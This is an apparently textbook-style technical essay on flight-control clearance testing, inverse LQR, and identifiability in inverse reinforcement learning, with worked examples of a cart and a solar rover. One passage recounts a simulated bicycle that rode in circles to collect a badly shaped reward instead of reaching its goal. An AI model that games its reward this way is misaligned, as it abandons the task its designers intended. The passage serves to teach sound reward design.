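Clearance determines where in the flight envelope, the range of permitted speeds, altitudes and angles of attack, the aircraft is safe to fly. The aircraft must be stable there with a sufficient margin. At each point, engineers look for the combination of mass, balance, aerodynamic errors and sensor errors that brings the loop gain closest to instability. They plot the loop gain on a chart with a forbidden zone around the critical value. They change one actuator at a time, then all of them together, as a drop in hydraulic pressure might. They also test whether the pilot's reactions could set off an oscillation and whether a sharp pull-up exceeds the limits on angle of attack and load.

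The boundaries of the forbidden zone come from practical experience, not from a calculation. Selier and colleagues say that a small violation need not lead to restrictions on the aircraft if further investigation shows it is harmless. Otherwise the manufacturer has to change the controller or forbid part of the flight envelope.

NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations*, a 2022 bulletin, sets similar standards for rockets. It recommends that control of a launch vehicle's basic motion tolerate a change in gain by a factor of 2 and a phase shift of 30° under nominal conditions. When engineers vary the vehicle's parameters over their likely ranges, tolerance of a factor of 1.4 in gain and 20° in phase is enough. A design that falls short needs a study of the physics, harsher simulations and a comparison with alternative controllers. NASA may accept smaller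 margins once a vehicle has flown successfully and tests have confirmed the model.

Engineers run these tests on a computed controller rather than including them as terms in the cost. In *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems*, Lavretsky and Krstic (2026) write that flight control practice treats such constraints as "for the analysis, not the design". They study a rocking motion that delta-winged aircraft develop at low speed, using a simulated F-16. They compute the LQR gain from a model without actuators, then add the actuators and check the result. In one design, the aileron gain can increase without limit before the loop becomes unstable in the model without actuators, but only by a factor of about 16 in the model with them. A higher weight on sideslip suppresses the rocking better, but makes the loop so fast that it could excite vibrations in the aircraft's structure.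 This risk limits how high the weight can be set, although the cost has no term for structural vibration.

Lavretsky and Krstic also add an estimate of the disturbing airflow so that the controller can counteract it. In a rolling manoeuvre, the full correction reduced sideslip by 48 percent, but the rudder hit its stop and spent 4.5 percent of the time moving at its maximum speed. They therefore kept only 40 percent of the correction, a figure they found by trial. The smaller correction reduced sideslip by about 29 percent, and the rudder moved at its maximum speed only 0.2 percent of the time.

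Even a controller designed for robustness needs separate final tests. In *HAP-alpha*, Weiser and Kier (2026) describe the controller of a solar-powered stratospheric aircraft that the German Aerospace Center is developing. They designed it with H∞ control, which limits the worst amplification of disturbances at any frequency rather than an average cost. They adjusted the weights until the controller met targets for speed of response, overshoot and margins. They then ran 1,000 simulations with random gusts and errors in the aerodynamic model. A structural load exceeded its limit in 0.5 percent of the simulations, which led to changes in the controller.

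Random simulations can miss rare combinations, so Weiser and Kier also used an optimiser to search for the worst case. It found violations of four of the six limits:

| Quantity | Limit | Worst case, full range | Worst case, first flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll angle | 7° | 8.6° | 5.5° |
| Vertical load | 2 g | 2.39 g | 2.0 g |
| Highest airspeed / maximum permitted speed | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
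| Stall speed / lowest airspeed | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

A value above 1 in the last row means the aircraft flew slower than its stall speed. The speed and load violations occurred when the simulated flight began 1 m/s outside the intended speed range, a safety margin included in the search. For the first flight, Weiser and Kier restricted the aircraft to altitudes below 500 m and a starting airspeed of 10 m/s. The search found no violations under those conditions, and they cleared the controller for that flight only.

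## Which quadratic costs explain a linear controller

In the design work described so far, an engineer picks a cost and computes a controller from it. In inverse optimal control, the engineer starts from observed behaviour and looks for the costs under which that behaviour is optimal. They might do this to copy a skilled operator's judgement, or to predict what a controller will do when its task changes.

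The linear-quadratic case has exact answers. Suppose an observer knows the matrices A and B and the exact gain K in the policy u = −Kx. Some gains are not optimal for any quadratic cost of the usual form, and most of the others are optimal for infinitely many.

### Kalman's test

Kalman settled which gains are possible for a machine with one input in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). The cost is the integral of xᵀQx + ru², where r is positive and xᵀQx is never negative. Take a controllable machine, meaning one whose input can drive the state anywhere, and a gain that makes it stable. Kalman proved that the gain is optimal for some cost of this form exactly when

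|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

This inequality also gives LQR its stability margins. Any stabilising gain that satisfies it is optimal for some quadratic cost.

For the unit-mass cart with u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂, the loop gain is (k₁ + jωk₂)/(jω)², and therefore

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + [k₁² + (k₂² − 2k₁)ω²]/ω⁴

The bracket stays non-negative at high frequencies only if k₂² ≥ 2k₁, which means the damping ratio is at least 0.71. With any controller that is optimal for a cost of this form, a cart released from rest therefore overshoots by at most 4.3 percent.

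The gain (1, 1) fails. It is perfectly stable, but its damping ratio is 0.5, the cart overshoots by 16 percent, and |1 + L| drops to 0.87 at ω = √2. Running the cart's gain formulas backwards with r = 1 shows what goes wrong:

q₁ = k₁² and q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁

For the gain (1, 1), the velocity weight q₂ comes out as −1, so the cost would have to reward speed. This gain does minimise the integral of x₁² − x₂² + u² among inputs that bring the cart to rest at the target. It therefore counts as optimal only if the observer allows negative weights. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) points to uses for such weights in mathematical finance, crowd evacuation and the automatic steering of ships.

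Passing the test is weak evidence of how a controller was designed. A mechanic could tie the cart to its target with a spring of stiffness 1 and a damper of strength 2, without minimising any cost, and the resulting gain (1, 2) would pass.

A controller with several inputs can fail to be optimal for another reason. For example, if the controller directly sets the velocity of a point in the plane, so x₁′ = u₁ and x₂′ = u₂, then u₁ = −x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = x₁ − x₂ make the point spiral into the target. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions that an optimal gain must meet, and one is that the matrix KB has a full set of real eigenvectors. Here it has none, because KB turns every vector by 45 degrees. No cost built from xᵀQx and uᵀRu therefore makes the spiral optimal, even if the state weights can be negative.

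### Costs that multiply states by inputs

Both failures disappear if the cost may also contain products of states and inputs. Jameson and Kreindler showed in *Inverse Problem of Linear Optimal Control* (1973) that every linear policy is then optimal for something. It is easy to see why. With one input, consider the cost

∫ (u + Kx)² dt

Multiplying out (u + Kx)² gives u² + 2uKx + (Kx)², a quadratic cost with a product term in u and x. The cost is never negative, and it is zero when u = −Kx. For the cart with gain (1, 1), the integrand is (u + x₁ + x₂)².

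This cost only restates the policy, so it can't be used to find a new one when the machine changes. Take the unstable system x′ = x + u with its least-effort policy u = −2x, and suppose the actuator loses 60 percent of its strength. Under the old policy, the state now grows. Minimizing (u + 2x)² still gives that policy, but an observer who had recovered the cost u² and the requirement that the state return to zero could compute the optimal policy for the weakened machine, u = −5x, which does return the state to zero.

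Product terms have legitimate uses. Bernhardsson and Åström's decay penalty, applied to the cart's speed, is (x₂′ + αx₂)². Since x₂′ is the input, expanding the square gives a product of input and state. Ruling out product terms is an assumption about the controller that no measurement of K can confirm, but if an observer allows all of them, no linear policy could contradict the hypothesis that the controller minimizes a quadratic cost.

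### One gain, many costs

For the cart with gain (1, 2), if the cost has no product terms and r = 1, the backward formulas give q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 2, so the cost is x₁² + 2x₂² + u². Another standard construction, which works for any machine with one input, factors the numerator of |1 + L|² − 1. Here the numerator is 1 + 2ω², the squared size of 1 + √2·jω, which gives the cost (x₁ + √2x₂)² + u² = x₁² + 2x₂² + 2√2x₁x₂ + u². The two costs differ only in the term 2√2x₁x₂, and both make the gain (1, 2) optimal.

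In fact, the gain (1, 2) is optimal for every cost with r = 1 and

Q = [[1, c], [c, 2]], where |c| ≤ √2

The limit on c keeps xᵀQx from going negative. The extra term in the cost is 2cx₁x₂. Since x₂ is the rate of change of x₁, this term is the rate of change of cx₁², and over any motion that ends at the target it integrates to −cx₁(0)². The controller cannot change that value because it depends only on the starting position.

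The controller's score still depends on which cost is used. For a cart starting at rest 0.5 m from the target, the lowest achievable cost is 0.25 × (2 − c), which is 0.25 when c = 1 and 0.75 when c = −1. The sign of c also changes what the cost appears to discourage, since a positive c penalises moving away from the target and a negative c penalises moving towards it. An observer who published either finding would be describing a preference that has no effect on the cart.

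The same thing happens on other machines. Let S be any symmetric matrix with SB = 0. Then the rate of change of xᵀSx is xᵀ(AᵀS + SA)x, with no contribution from the input, so replacing Q by

Q + AᵀS + SA

changes the total cost by an amount that depends only on the starting state. The optimal policy stays the same as long as the new state weight is still non-negative. Machine-learning researchers use the same device in more general problems under the name of potential shaping. For the cart, SB = 0 leaves one free entry in S, which is c.

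With n states and m independent inputs, S has (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 free entries. The F-4 model that Harvey, Stein and Doyle used has six states and two inputs, so S has ten free entries. Even if R is known exactly, the gain determines only 11 of the 21 numbers in Q. The freedom vanishes when a machine has an independent input for every state, as Yu and Ni (2026) note in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, because SB = 0 then forces S to be zero. Few machines have that many inputs, and even a cart driven by a force has no input that changes its position directly.

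This surplus is harmless for a designer, and even convenient. Because of it, Harvey and colleagues needed only n numbers to describe every optimal controller of a machine with one input. It becomes a problem only when someone wants to work out the cost from the controller.

*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) gives a discrete-time example that amounts to a simplified cart. At each step, the velocity v changes by u and the position p changes by the old velocity. Let the true cost be p² + u² per step, with no weight on velocity. Adding α(v² + 2vp) leaves the policy unchanged for any α between 0 and 1, because the added term equals α times the change in p² from one step to the next. No amount of data on the controller's behaviour can therefore show whether the velocity weight is 0 or 0.9.

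Zhang and Ringh nevertheless construct an estimator that works from noisy trajectories of a machine under random disturbances. The cost it returns may not be the true one, but the gain computed from that cost converges to the true gain as the number of trajectories grows. This is enough for someone who only wants to imitate the controller on the same machine.

### Assumptions about the weights

The simplest way to choose one cost from the family is to require Q to be diagonal. For the cart this forces c = 0, and the gain then determines both state weights. Engineers often start with diagonal weights, so the assumption has some basis. But the cost for the house with one heater had off-diagonal entries, so an observer who assumed a diagonal Q there could not recover it.

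The assumption also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose someone records the cart's motion as y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ instead of position and velocity. Every cost of the form

αy₁² + (1 − α)y₂² + u², with α between 0 and 1

is diagonal in these coordinates, and every one of them yields the same policy, with gains 1 and √3 on position and velocity. The difference y₁² − y₂² equals 4x₁x₂, the free term again.

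Once r is fixed, the requirement that xᵀQx never be negative is sometimes enough by itself to determine Q. If the cart's gain is (1, √2), exactly on the boundary of Kalman's test, the velocity weight is zero, so any non-zero c would make xᵀQx negative for some state. The same requirement excludes almost nothing when the true weights are well above zero.

The input weight needs an assumption too. With one input, r sets only the overall scale of the cost, so it can be fixed at 1 without loss of generality. With several inputs, R also contains the relative weights on the actuators, and most studies take R to be the identity matrix. Cao and colleagues instead study when R can be recovered, for tasks with a fixed end time, where the optimal gain K(t) varies during the task. If the observer already knows the state weights, including any extra weight on the final state, R is unique exactly when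 the rows of K(t), one for each actuator, are linearly independent over the whole task. An actuator that the controller never uses has a row of zeros, so its weight can't be determined. R is also not unique if two actuators always move in the same proportion.

If the observer knows only the weight F on the final state, the gain K at the last instant can be enough to find R. At that instant RK = BᵀF, which determines R if F penalises every direction and no actuator duplicates another.

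### What the end of a task reveals

A fixed end time can also reveal the cart's missing c. Suppose the cost runs only to time T and puts no extra weight on the final state. The free term then adds up to

cx₁(T)² − cx₁(0)²

The controller can influence the first part, so c now in effect penalizes the cart's final position, and the policy changes as the end approaches. With the same Q = [[1, c], [c, 2]] and r = 1, the optimal gain on position with 0.1 s left is 0.10 when c = 1 and 0.005 when c = 0. When c = −1 it is −0.09, so the controller pushes the cart away from the target.

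This evidence is useful only if the observer knows the final weight. A controller with c = 1 and no final weight behaves exactly like one with c = 0 and a weight of 1 on the squared final position. More generally, Yu and Ni prove that whenever Q changes by AᵀS + SA, subtracting S from the final weight restores the original policy at every moment of the task.

Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018) prove in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* that the gains determine Q completely when the final weight is zero, R is the identity matrix, and the task has at least n + 2 time points (four for the cart). The proof supposes that two state weights differing by D produce the same gains at every step, then works backwards from the end. The last input is zero under both weights because the final state has no cost. For the gains to match one step earlier, BᵀD must be zero. The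 step before that also requires BᵀAᵀD = 0, the next Bᵀ(Aᵀ)²D = 0, and so on. Each earlier step constrains D in directions that the input takes one step longer to affect. In a controllable system, n of these equations cover every direction, so D must be zero.

An observer usually has trajectories rather than gains. Zhang and colleagues show that n trajectories suffice to determine Q if their second-to-last states are linearly independent, which is easy to check. A single trajectory is sometimes enough. In an example with three states and 15 time points, the equations from one trajectory left Q undetermined along one direction, but moving Q either way along it would have made xᵀQx negative for some state x, so the true Q was the only candidate.

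Noise makes this harder because no cost fits the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues choose the Q whose predicted trajectories lie closest to the observed ones, and prove that this estimate converges to the true Q as the number of trajectories grows. In simulations of 200 random two-state systems, the error generally fell as trajectories were added, but their search may stop at a poor local solution. Zhang and Ringh's later method avoids this problem by solving a convex problem, and it also allows negative weights and tasks of different lengths. It needs starting states in every direction from the target and at least one task with n + 1 or more time points.

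### Identifiable in principle, blurred in practice

Weights can be provably unique and still be hard to measure. Near the end of the task, the cart's three candidates differed in position gain by about 0.1, so at 0.5 m from the target their forces differed by about 0.05 N, which modest sensor noise could hide.

Yu and Ni study how precisely the data determine the cost in the harder case where the observer does not know A or B either. If the gain were constant, the observer could not separate A from B, because the trajectories would determine only A − BK. When the gain changes towards the end of a task, the observer sees several such combinations and can separate the two. To make the cost unique as well, Yu and Ni assume that the final weight is a known multiple of Q and fix the overall scale of R. They then compute three indices, which measure how many directions the observed states cover,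 how richly the gain varies, and how clearly a change in the weights would violate the conditions for optimality. If the third index is zero and Q is positive definite, other costs fit equally well. If it is small, a little noise can produce a large error in the weights.

They tested this on a simulated system with four states and two inputs:

| Data | Relative error in the weights | Mismatch in behaviour |
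|---|---|---|
| 16 trajectories, 2 s task | 0.047 | 0.0007 |
| 8 trajectories, 0.2 s task, starting states one-fifth as large | 0.677 | 0.102 |
| 12 trajectories, 2 s task, weights fitted to the first 0.09 s | 0.658 | 0.525 |

The last column compares the original trajectories with those of a controller recomputed from the recovered model and weights. The second row changes three things at once, so it's unclear how much the shorter task contributed to the worse result. In the third row, the estimates of A and B were nearly as accurate as in the first, with an error of 0.066 against 0.063, but the weights were badly wrong. The gain had little time to change in 0.09 s, and many different weights fit such a short record about equally well.

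The good result in the first row also depended partly on prior knowledge, because the software assumed, correctly, that the weights were diagonal. In a separate check without noise, Yu and Ni dropped that assumption, and the error in the weights fell from 6.4 to 0.6 percent as the time between samples shrank from 0.02 s to 0.0025 s. So the method can find a full Q, at least from perfect measurements.

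### Controllers that keep replanning

Under model predictive control, an observer never sees the later gains that would reveal c if the end time were fixed. The controller replans at every step over a horizon of the same length, so it never reaches the end of a plan and applies the same gain at every step.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) gives limits on what an observer who knows A, B and the horizon can learn about the cost. The cost may include linear terms, which appear when the target is not zero, so the policy has the form u = Mx + b. Once the scale of the cost is fixed, the observer can determine the rest only if it has no more unknowns than the number of input values observed. The number of unknowns also can't exceed m(n + 1), the count of numbers in M and b, however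 long the observer watches. Without linear terms, b is zero and this second limit drops to mn. For the cart that limit is 2, so the observer can't determine all three independent entries of a symmetric Q.

These limits are necessary but not sufficient. For example, if only the n + m linear terms are unknown, the data determine at most m combinations of them, and further observations add no information after the first exact one.

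The observer may still predict the controller perfectly. Jin and colleagues prove that all costs that reproduce the observed inputs also give the same input at every state in the affine hull of the observed states, which is the line through two points or the plane through three. An observer who has seen the cart at rest 1 m and 2 m from its target can predict its input at rest at any distance, but not necessarily when it is moving. Further observations on the same line add nothing. Off the hull, the prediction error is at most proportional to the distance from it. When the cost has no linear terms, the guarantee covers every weighted sum of the observed states, so for the cart, two states that aren't multiples of each other are enough to predict its input at every state.

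But a plain regression of inputs on states achieves the same thing without any cost. The reason to recover a cost is that the observer can optimise it again when circumstances change. Jin and colleagues tested this on a model equivalent to the unit-mass cart, with a controller that replanned every 0.2 s over a horizon of ten steps. The true cost had r = 0.05 and Q = [[2, 0.25], [0.25, 0.8]]. From eight exact observations of states and inputs, they recovered a Q and, separately, fitted a policy directly. They then shortened the controller's horizon and compared the two methods' predictions at 1,000 new states.

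| Method | Mean error, horizon 4 | Mean error, horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered cost, optimised for the new horizon | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Policy fitted to the old behaviour | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| Cost recovered by treating the data as a single plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |

The recovered Q was off by 0.24 (the root of the summed squared errors in its entries), but it predicted far better than the fitted policy. The policy had matched the old behaviour exactly, but it failed because a controller with a shorter horizon uses smaller gains, and how much smaller can't be determined from a fitted gain. With 5 percent noise in the recorded inputs, the recovered cost had errors of 0.14 and 0.35, against 0.68 and 1.84 for the fitted policy. With noise, the method in the last row, which wrongly treats eight separate decisions as one eight-step plan, had an error of 0.34 at horizon 2, about the same as the correct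 method.

This is a real advantage for the recovered cost, but the data did not guarantee it. Q had three unknown entries and the limit was two, so other costs fitted the observations just as well. How badly one of them could have predicted is easy to calculate. Keep the diagonal of the true Q and change the off-diagonal entry from 0.25 to −1. The gains on position and velocity are then:

| | Horizon 10 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 2 |
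|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 3.73, 3.62 | 3.05, 3.42 | 1.95, 2.97 |
| Off-diagonal entry −1 | 3.61, 3.58 | −0.45, 2.42 | −2.35, 1.84 |
| Fitted policy | 3.73, 3.62 | 3.73, 3.62 | 3.73, 3.62 |

At horizon 10, the altered cost produces gains within about 3 percent of the true ones, and small adjustments to its diagonal would make them match. At horizon 2, it predicts that the controller will push the cart away from its target, a much worse prediction than the fitted policy's. The search in the experiment ended close to the true cost by luck. An observer could rely less on luck by recording the controller at two horizons, which would provide four gains for the three unknowns.

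## Recovering rewards in general decision problems

The results on recovering the cart's cost assume linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Many decisions, such as a robot's choice of corridor, fit neither assumption. Machine-learning researchers study the same inverse problem, which they call inverse reinforcement learning, in a more general model called a Markov decision process.

A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. An agent that takes action a in state s receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). That probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The agent maximises the average of the total

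r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For example, a solar-powered rover spends each minute in a sunny spot or a shaded one, then presses one of two buttons. The left button puts it in the sun for the next minute, and the right button puts it in the shade. It earns 1 for each minute in the sun, and γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is always to press left.

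An observer who sees only this policy learns very little about the reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In every state, the observed action must lead to a total reward at least as high as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any policy, because every total is then zero. So does a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for all others, which only restates the policy, like the cost (u + Kx)² for the cart.

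### Potential shaping

Designers sometimes add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, but these can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016) gives an example in lecture slides. A bicycle earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every move. The designer then adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward now earns 2 and moving back loses 1, for a total of 1, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by repeating these moves forever than by reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

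The hint becomes harmless if the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over a whole trajectory the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

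Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, and discounting shrinks the last positive term to zero. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same. The free term in the cart's cost, 2cx₁x₂, is the undiscounted, continuous-time version, with a potential proportional to x₁².

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition without this form changes the optimal policy in some environment. In a particular environment, however, many other changes to the reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged.

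### What a randomised policy reveals

A rover that always presses left shows which button is better, but not by how much. If it sometimes presses right, the frequencies carry that information, provided the observer knows how the randomness arises. The usual assumption is entropy regularisation. At each step the agent receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, which is the average of −log π(a | s) and is largest when all actions are equally likely. The number λ is the temperature. The optimal policy is then

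π(a | s) = exp((r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s))/λ)

where v(s) is the highest total the agent can expect from state s, including the bonuses, and E is the average over next states. The KL penalty in language-model training has the same effect, except that it pulls the policy towards a reference model instead of towards equal probabilities.

Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

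The observer can learn π and T from a long enough record, but not v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that every choice of v gives a reward that explains the policy. To check this, substitute the formula into the expression for the highest achievable total:

λ log Σ exp((r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)])/λ) = λ log(exp(v(s)/λ) Σ π(a | s)) = v(s)

The sums are over actions, and the last step holds because the probabilities add up to one. So the policy leaves exactly one free number per state. In a one-step language task, which has no next state, this is one unknown constant per prompt, as *IR³* (2026) notes.

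More recent theorems extend this ambiguity to broader settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for continuous states and actions over a fixed number of steps, two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, except in situations the agent has no chance of reaching. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) shows that a score recovered from demonstrations can be used to rank the actions within a state exactly, but not to tell whether one state is better than another.

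### Three explanations for one rover

Set the rover's temperature to 1. Both places offer the same choices for the next minute, so v is higher in the sun by exactly the 1 that the rover earns there. The rover then presses left with probability σ(0.9), or 71 percent. At least three rewards explain this equally well:

- a sun reward of 1 for each minute spent in the sun
- an arrival reward of 0.9 for each press that puts or keeps the rover in the sun
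- a button reward of 0.9 for each press of the left button

The arrival reward is the sun reward after potential shaping, with Φ equal to 1 in the sun and 0 in the shade. The button reward pays the same as the arrival reward as long as the left button leads to the sun. The three rewards make different predictions once something changes:

| Reward | Presses left now | After a repair swaps the buttons | If γ falls to 0.5 |
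|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 71% | 29% | 62% |
| Arrival | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| Button | 71% | 71% | 71% |

If an engineer recovered the button reward and used it to retrain the rover after the repair, the rover would spend most of its time in the shade.

### Observing the same agent under different conditions

The differences in the table can also help the observer. Suppose the observer sees the rover at both discount factors, and its reward stays the same. Let g be the extra reward for pressing left instead of right, and d the amount by which v is higher in the sun. The log-odds of pressing left are g + γd, so

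0.9 = g + 0.9d₁ and 0.5 = g + 0.5d₂

The rover behaves the same way in both places, so by the reward formula, d is the difference between the rewards for pressing the same button in the sun and in the shade. That difference is the same at both discount factors, so d₁ = d₂. The solution is d = 1 and g = 0, which gives the sun reward, up to a constant added to every reward.

In general, the observer writes the reward formula once for each agent and sets the two equal. This gives one linear equation for every state and action, with the values of v₁ and v₂ as unknowns. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that the solution is unique up to a constant when the two problems differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the blocks

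[I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)]

where T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the matrices of transition probabilities, and stack the blocks for all the actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the rover, the rank is 3, as required.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch tested the idea on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Using only the policy for γ = 0.95, their search reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly from six random starts but found the wrong reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

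The two conditions must differ by more than the noise in the data. In the rover's case, d is the difference in log-odds divided by the difference in γ. An error of 0.01 in one agent's log-odds shifts d by 0.025 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1, which is as large as the reward itself, if they are 0.9 and 0.89. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 49,000 observed presses.

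A change in dynamics can also identify the reward. Swapping the rover's buttons while keeping γ at 0.9 again gives rank 3. But the theorem assumes the reward is a fixed function of the state and action. The arrival reward depends on where the action leads, and it fits the behaviour both before and after the swap. If the observer allows rewards of this kind, no number of new environments with the same γ can separate the arrival reward from the sun reward, because potential shaping preserves the policy under any dynamics.

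A deadline can take the place of a second environment, as it did for the cart. If the rover stops after a fixed number of minutes and its final position earns nothing, the sun reward makes it press each button half the time at the last step, while the button reward still makes it press left 71 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021 for problems without randomness, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extended it to random transitions. The result requires that the reward stay the same over time, that the observer know the final reward, and that the agent be able to reach every state at the same time step. A machine that always alternates between two groups of states fails the last condition. For such a machine, adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other never changes its behaviour.

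### When no environment is enough

Suppose the rover also earns 5 every Tuesday. It can't change the day of the week, so the bonus adds the same amount to the total for every policy. Rolland and colleagues proved that if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, we cannot identify the reward however many agents we observe. Such variables, often weather or stock prices, are common in economics.

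An observer who cannot determine the reward may still be able to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues showed that the recovered reward is guaranteed to give an optimal policy in a new environment exactly when watching an agent there would reveal nothing further about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction. Observing four agents, each facing a different distribution of winds, did not determine the reward, but the recovered reward still gave the optimal policy for winds that none of them had faced.

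Observers can also add assumptions about the reward. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, far below the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, remaining capital and new investment. This assumption made the weights exactly identifiable, and the team recovered their true values of 1, 1 and −1. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward is sparse (most entries are zero) or has low rank (a few patterns generate all the entries).

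Economists have studied the same ambiguity in models of consumers' and firms' choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the identification theorem to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. A common remedy is a normalisation, an extra condition that selects one reward from the equivalent ones, as in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward can be recovered exactly if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

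A normalisation recovers the true reward only if the assumption behind it is correct. If the observer of the rover assumes that pressing right always earns zero, the formula's unique solution is the button reward. If the observer instead assumes that the reward depends only on the state, the same data give the sun reward, which also fits the observed policy perfectly.

### Which ambiguities matter

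A reward with several equivalent versions is a problem only if the versions lead to different results in use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, made this into a formal test. Take all the rewards that would produce the same unlimited data. The data are sufficient for a given use exactly when all those rewards give the same result in that use. They worked out what each common kind of data leaves undetermined, for rewards that may also depend on the next state:

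| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| A randomised policy with known temperature | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
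| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least the overall scale, and in some environments much more | Not always |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the error rate shows how far apart two options are in reward. Suppose a rater always prefers outcome C to B and B to A. The rewards for A, B and C could be 0, 1 and 10, or they could be 0, 1 and 1.5. An agent choosing between B for certain and an even chance of A or C should gamble under the first set of rewards but not under the second. Learning this extra information from noise depends on the assumed error formula being right, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely match such models exactly.

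The last column of the table applies only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot crosses a bridge and falls off one time in ten. Arriving is worth 10 and falling is worth −50, so crossing is worth 4 on average. A reward of 0 for arriving and 40 for falling gives the same average, so we can't tell from the robot's policy which reward it was trained on. If rain raises the chance of falling to one half, crossing is worth −20 under the true reward and 20 under the alternative. If waiting is worth 0, a robot trained on the true reward waits, and one trained on the alternative crosses.

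Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen wherever the dynamics change. Whatever average rewards we choose for the affected actions, some reward function produces them and still fits the old policy. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, so it doesn't contradict the recovery theorems for rewards of the form r(s, a). Comparisons of trajectories can rule out the false reward for the bridge, because a rater sees whether the robot fell.

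The choice of training environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that have the same reward features but different layouts. Feedback from one layout produced a reward that worked in both, but even unlimited feedback from the other left ambiguities that could cause failures in the first.

In games, what an observer can learn about one player's reward also depends on how the other player behaves. If a leader always chooses between two moves with equal probability, the follower's responses reveal only the average of the follower's rewards against those moves. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) therefore replaces exact recovery with the weaker goal of finding a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

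*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a kind of average for cases where the remaining rewards lead to different policies in a new setting. An average can still be a poor choice. For the rover with swapped buttons, averaging the sun and button rewards makes it press each button half the time, so it would spend half its time in the sun, compared with 71 percent under the sun reward. One more observation after the swap would show which of the two rewards was wrong.

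## Inferring what people optimise

Robots that work near people need to predict where those people will walk or reach. One approach is to apply inverse optimal control to recorded movements and use the recovered cost function to predict new ones. This approach relies on the hypothesis that people's movements minimise a cost function, whereas an LQR controller is known to have one because an engineer wrote it down.

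### Tracking tasks in 1965

A year after Kalman published his test for optimal gains, Obermayer and Muckler applied his mathematics to people. They used linear models that other researchers had fitted to people's responses in manual tracking, a task in which a person watches an error on a display and moves a control to cancel it. They treated each model as a control law and solved the Riccati equation backwards for the weights. They fixed the input weight at 1, assumed a diagonal Q and ignored the person's reaction delay.

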